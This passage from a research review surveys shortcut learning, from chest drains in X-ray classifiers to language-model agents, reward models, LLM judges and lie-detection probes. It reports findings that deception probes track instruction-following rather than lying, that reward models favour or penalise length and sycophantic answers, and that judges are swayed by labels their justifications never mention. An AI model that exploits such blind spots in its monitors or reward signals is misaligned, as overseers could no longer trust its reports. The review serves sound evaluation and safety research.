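*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that an apparent gap between patient groups may reflect their mix of cases. It addresses this by sampling the same combinations of finding and label for every group. That would not have been enough here, because men and women with the same label differed in how often they had drains.

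The search also turned up a new suspect. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, the researchers noticed that the best and worst clusters differed in how many images showed the cables of a heart monitor. They checked 100 images from each:

| Cases | Cables in worst cluster | Cables in best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

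The pattern reverses between the classes, as expected if the network treats cables as a sign of disease. However, the researchers, who were not experts, labelled the cables themselves and did not test the effect of removing them. Patients on a heart monitor may also differ from others in many other visible ways.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer models learn from X-rays paired with written reports instead of from a fixed list of diagnoses. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them without further training by comparing each image with a phrase naming the disease and a phrase for no findings. They ran the test once using only collapsed lungs with drains and once using only those without.

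Five of the six models did better on cases with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and recall that adjusts for how common the disease is. The sixth was no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in another dataset, so it had little accuracy to lose. Learning from reports evidently doesn't prevent the problem, although in this comparison, as in the original one, cases without drains may simply be harder.

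Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in one of the same six models after training a simple classifier on its embeddings. The AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This is weak evidence that the shortcut is small, because their counts suggest that they compared collapsed lungs with drains only against other images with drains. A drain would then raise every score in the comparison without changing the ranking, so even a model that relied heavily on drains might show no gap.

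The drain labels were also unreliable. An automatic classifier had supplied them for patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected.

A classifier can perform poorly on a group of images that recorded attributes don't reveal. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* clusters X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. A network that detected fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.645 on the worst cluster of NIH images, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 on groups defined by age, sex or view. Choosing the worst of several clusters exaggerates this difference. The study didn't establish what made these images unusual, so the cause of the group is still unknown.

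### When a drain is sound evidence

Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so whether the drain is a spurious feature depends on the clinical question. In an emergency department, most patients with a collapsed lung have not yet been treated and have no drain. A network that relies on drains will miss them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that untreated cases are the life-threatening ones, while treated cases are usually benign.

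On a ward where doctors check whether drained lungs have re-expanded, every patient has a drain. Its presence therefore can't distinguish those who have recovered, and a network that relies on it will raise false alarms. A drain is useful, however, when a hospital searches its archive for patients who have ever had a collapsed lung, especially if the air has already gone.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* cites earlier work by Oakden-Rayner, which found that images taken after treatment for a collapsed lung could still be labeled positive. If the lung in such an image has re-expanded, the chest drain may be the only visible feature that matches the label, and training will reward the network for detecting it.

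Testing at another hospital may not expose a model's reliance on chest drains either, because doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. It is a good way to catch cues specific to one hospital, such as Mount Sinai's image format. Zech and colleagues warn that models exploiting common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use. A model meant for emergency use has to be tested only on untreated patients.

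### An agent that searched because of a tag

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools such as web search. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good outcomes, can teach it to call a tool for the wrong reason. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. They rewarded it only for a correct final answer.

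In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. After training, they gave the agent the same maths problems with and without the cue:

effect of the cue = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

The table shows the results for advanced problems and for school problems from a dataset the agent had not trained on.

| Cue | Advanced maths, with / without | School maths, with / without |
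|---|---|---|
| Tag resembling a web-index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Tag reading "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points. For agents trained without any cue, adding one changed the search rate by less than 2 points, so the cues had little effect until training linked them to search.

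The needless searches often didn't harm the answers. With the web-index tag, the agent's accuracy on school maths was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without it. Looking for groups of wrong answers would probably have missed this shortcut, which appears only in the record of tool calls.

Adding cues that suggested programming to the maths problems did not produce a matching effect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's competence at maths. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but its accuracy on maths hardly changed, so it may never have learned a habit of using Python that a cue could trigger.

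Swapping the cues gave some support to this explanation. Search-related cues attached to maths problems had no meaningful effect on the use of Python, and programming cues attached to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so a cue's meaning also seems to have to fit the tool. The role of competence remains a hypothesis, because the comparison covers only one task that the agent learned and one that it didn't.

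The effect also depended on how consistently the cue was paired with search. For the formatting instruction on advanced maths, the effect was 21.7 points at 100% consistency, about 12 points at 80% and 90%, and at most 2.1 points at 70% or below. The researchers see a possible threshold, but its position is uncertain because they trained only one agent per setting.

The remedy was to have another language model judge every tool call and to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy held up. But the judge treated any web search on a maths problem as unnecessary, so the agent may have learned only to never search on maths, rather than to ignore irrelevant cues in general.

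### Length and hedging in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Any shortcut in the reward model can therefore shape the language model's behaviour. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several such shortcuts.

To isolate the effect of length on reward models, researchers collected correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. They then had a language model expand the correct answers to about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer equally often before and after the expansion. An older model performed at chance on the original answers but usually chose the correct answer once it was longer. Several newer models instead favoured shorter answers, sometimes choosing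 a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

A simple correlation would have given the wrong direction for the effect of length in at least one of these newer models. On a general benchmark, that model's rewards had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length, even though the controlled test showed that it penalised padding. Longer answers in ordinary data may well be better, which would hide the penalty. The controlled test also has a weakness, since expanding an answer can make it less clear or introduce mistakes.

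The researchers then found the direction in each model's final embedding that separated long from short correct answers, and removed it. In the older model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer model, the correlation rose slightly, as expected if the penalty had shrunk. Average benchmark accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Opening a correct answer with an expression of doubt lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise judged correctly. Removing a single direction did not fix this, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

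A response's length can be legitimate evidence of its quality, just as a chest drain can be legitimate evidence of a collapsed lung. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of suppressing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. It also argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, each somewhat informative about quality. Suppressing one may therefore make a model rely more on another.

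### Labels that sway model judges

Developers also use language models to judge which of two responses is better. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swaps the labels. The responses stay the same, so a judge that relied only on their content would not change its verdict. On a set of creative-writing comparisons, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards the response labelled new, and Gemini's by 4%. The judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends this design to six kinds of label, including the author's gender and education.

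An analyst who trusted these justifications would have found no problem with the judges. The swap revealed the cue because it didn't depend on what the judges reported.

A judge may also change its verdict at random when asked the same question twice, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts the changes expected by chance. Across twelve tests of irrelevant changes, the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance and the older GPT-4o changed 8.7, so newer judges are not clearly more resistant. The study also counts an effect as a bias only if it exceeds a minimum size, because even a handful of changed verdicts would be statistically significant for a very consistent judge.

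### Lie detectors that track obedience

Some researchers try to detect lies by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes seemed to work at first, but every false answer and no true answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

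The researchers removed this cue by placing the same character instruction before both answers. They also wrote questions in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. For example, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers are (13) and [11]. The table gives the AUCs of four of the existing probes and a new one for separating true answers from false ones on the same model.

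| What the probe learned from | Instruction before false answers only | Instruction before both | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

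The low figures in the last column mean that the existing probes rated false answers that followed instructions as more truthful than true answers that disobeyed them. In their training data, true answers had usually been the obedient ones. The new probe's training data included questions where the model was told to answer wrongly, which broke that correlation. Because it had trained on conflicts similar to those in the last test, its perfect score there is unsurprising and less informative than its success with the characters, which were not in its training data.

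Obedience doesn't explain all of the probes' results. Two of the existing probes failed badly when telling the truth meant disobeying an instruction, but worked well on the characters. On another language model, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all the researchers' tests for unwanted cues, but only 0.17 on the characters when both answers followed the same instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other misleading cues remain to be found.

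*Position* (2026) tests whether deception probes raise false alarms on text that only resembles deception. In these tests, models answer sarcastically, play a game of giving wrong answers, or recite and translate a deceptive line for someone else. Existing probes often flagged these harmless outputs, which suggests that the probes respond to falsehood or to the framing of a text, not to an intention to deceive.

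### Recorded attributes and invented ones

Medical data usually include attributes that an analyst can correlate with the outliers, such as the hospital, the patient's sex or, in the skin-lesion audit, the year and image size. But the drains and monitor cables were not recorded, so someone had to see them before anyone could count them. Written reports can narrow the search, as the words "tube" and "line" did for Liu, Bhatia and Fetit.

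Text often comes without metadata, so the analyst has to extract attributes from the text itself. Some are simple to compute. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. These counts are exact, unlike the automatic drain labels, but they miss any attribute that no one thought to count.

Language models can propose less obvious attributes. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) starts with individual words that help a classifier spot fake reviews, uses a language model to suggest what broader pattern each might reflect, and tests whether that pattern also predicts fakes in new reviews. People who saw only the words tended to guess at their meaning and reached inconsistent conclusions.

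A proposed attribute may also be legitimate. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their pattern search to human preferences between responses, and apologetic refusals stood out in the safety questions, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing may well be the right response to a dangerous request. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on these patterns, so the result shows what a model could learn from the data, but not whether any model has learned it.

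A suspected cause is easier to test in text than in X-rays. Researchers can add a tag or swap two labels in seconds without changing anything else, whereas none of the X-ray studies above removed a drain from an image and ran the network again. The language-model experiments therefore give clearer evidence of cause, but mostly for cues that the researchers chose. The X-ray cases began with failures on real patients, but it is less clear whether the drain or the cable caused those failures or was only a proxy for the cause.
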